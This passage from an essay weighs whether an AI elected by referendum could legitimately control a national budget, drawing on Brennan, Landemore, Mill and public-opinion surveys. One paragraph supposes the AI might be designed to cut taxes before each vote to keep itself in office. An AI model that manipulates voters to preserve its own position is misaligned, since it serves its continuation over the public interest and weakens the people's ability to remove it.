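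Jason Brennan thinks real voters are often in that second position. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that most people have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never changes the result, and that they share the same misconceptions. He thinks citizens should be entitled to competent decisions from the electorate, just as a defendant is entitled to jurors who understand the case. He therefore takes seriously the idea of epistocracy, which gives more power to the knowledgeable. In one version, everyone states their preferences and takes a test of political knowledge, and statisticians estimate what the public would have chosen if well informed.

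Landemore's argument suggests that AI should join the discussion but not replace the people in it. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. If all 101 voters follow its advice, the majority is also right 80% of the time. The same voters could reach 84% by guessing independently, even if each of them were right much less often than the AI.

Brennan's argument is more favourable to the budget AI, which might also be the best available tool for estimating what an informed public would want. But his comparison with a jury also counts against using an AI whose competence is unproven, and competence at running a national budget would be very hard to prove.

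If voters are as ignorant as Brennan argues, AI could also help by informing them. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as people who used internet searches. That is encouraging, but voters have had search engines for decades and Brennan still finds them ignorant, so access to good answers may not be enough.

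Both sides also assume there is a correct answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether a bridge will carry lorries. But when the choice is between budgets A and B, calling a voter "right 55% of the time" means little until someone has decided how much weight the interests of the poorest should get.

### Would people vote for it?

Public attitudes depend heavily on how much the AI would decide. Germans in the 2026 study of AI-run deliberation were reluctant even to let software facilitate a discussion. In research by Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), British participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than humans in public decisions.

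An earlier survey seems to show the opposite. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons were against. Some of this support may reflect anger at politicians more than confidence in software, and humans would have kept the remaining seats.

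In an experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge decisions made by European Union politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated joint decision-making as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

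People's views of automated decisions also depend on what is being decided. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, people judged an algorithm as fair as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people seeking parole, and 68% objected to scoring people's finances from many kinds of consumer data.

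All but the two most recent of these studies predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a great deal. The studies suggest that voters would be unlikely to approve the budget AI in a referendum unless elected politicians kept a role. They also suggest that a government could win acceptance by pairing the AI with a minister and calling the arrangement joint, even if the minister had no more power to change the AI's decisions than Australia's aged-care assessors have.

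### Does the vote settle the matter?

In the thought experiment, the AI wins the referendum. Estlund's question about what entitles it to rule now has an answer that competence couldn't provide, which is that the voters appointed it. The 13.5 million people who voted no are in much the same position as the losing side in any election.

Over ten years, however, about six million people in a country of this size would reach voting age without having had a say, twice the winning margin of three million. The AI would also change, because its engineers would probably replace the underlying model several times. By year six it might weigh hospitals against railways quite differently from the system that people approved.

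John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom can't include the freedom to give up freedom. Giving an AI control of a budget for ten years is far less drastic. Countries already bind their future citizens with constitutions, treaties and thirty-year debts, and few people think these commitments are illegitimate. But most constitutions can be amended, and a parliament can usually leave a treaty. The budget AI would be unusual because voters would have no lawful way to stop it for ten years.

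Suppose the referendum had instead allowed a majority to end the arrangement in any year. The young could vote on it, and voters could reject a new version of the software. Pettit's poor region would still have to persuade other voters, but it would no longer depend on the AI's goodwill alone. If human staff could really take over again, the AI would be more like a very capable official who can be dismissed, and most of the objections about authority would be much weaker.

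Its supporters could object that this defeats the purpose. An AI that voters can remove next year has to stay popular, so designers who want to keep it in office might have it cut taxes before every vote, as politicians do. Countries make central banks independent partly to avoid this. Requiring two votes, a year apart, to end the arrangement could help, because it would give a brief panic time to pass without trapping anyone for a decade.

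Even if voters could easily end the AI's authority, they couldn't undo all the harm it had already done. If they took back the budget in year six, they would control future spending, but they wouldn't recover the money already spent, and a region might already have gone years without a hospital. The right to reverse the decision makes the AI's authority much easier to justify, but it would still be unsafe to start with a whole country.
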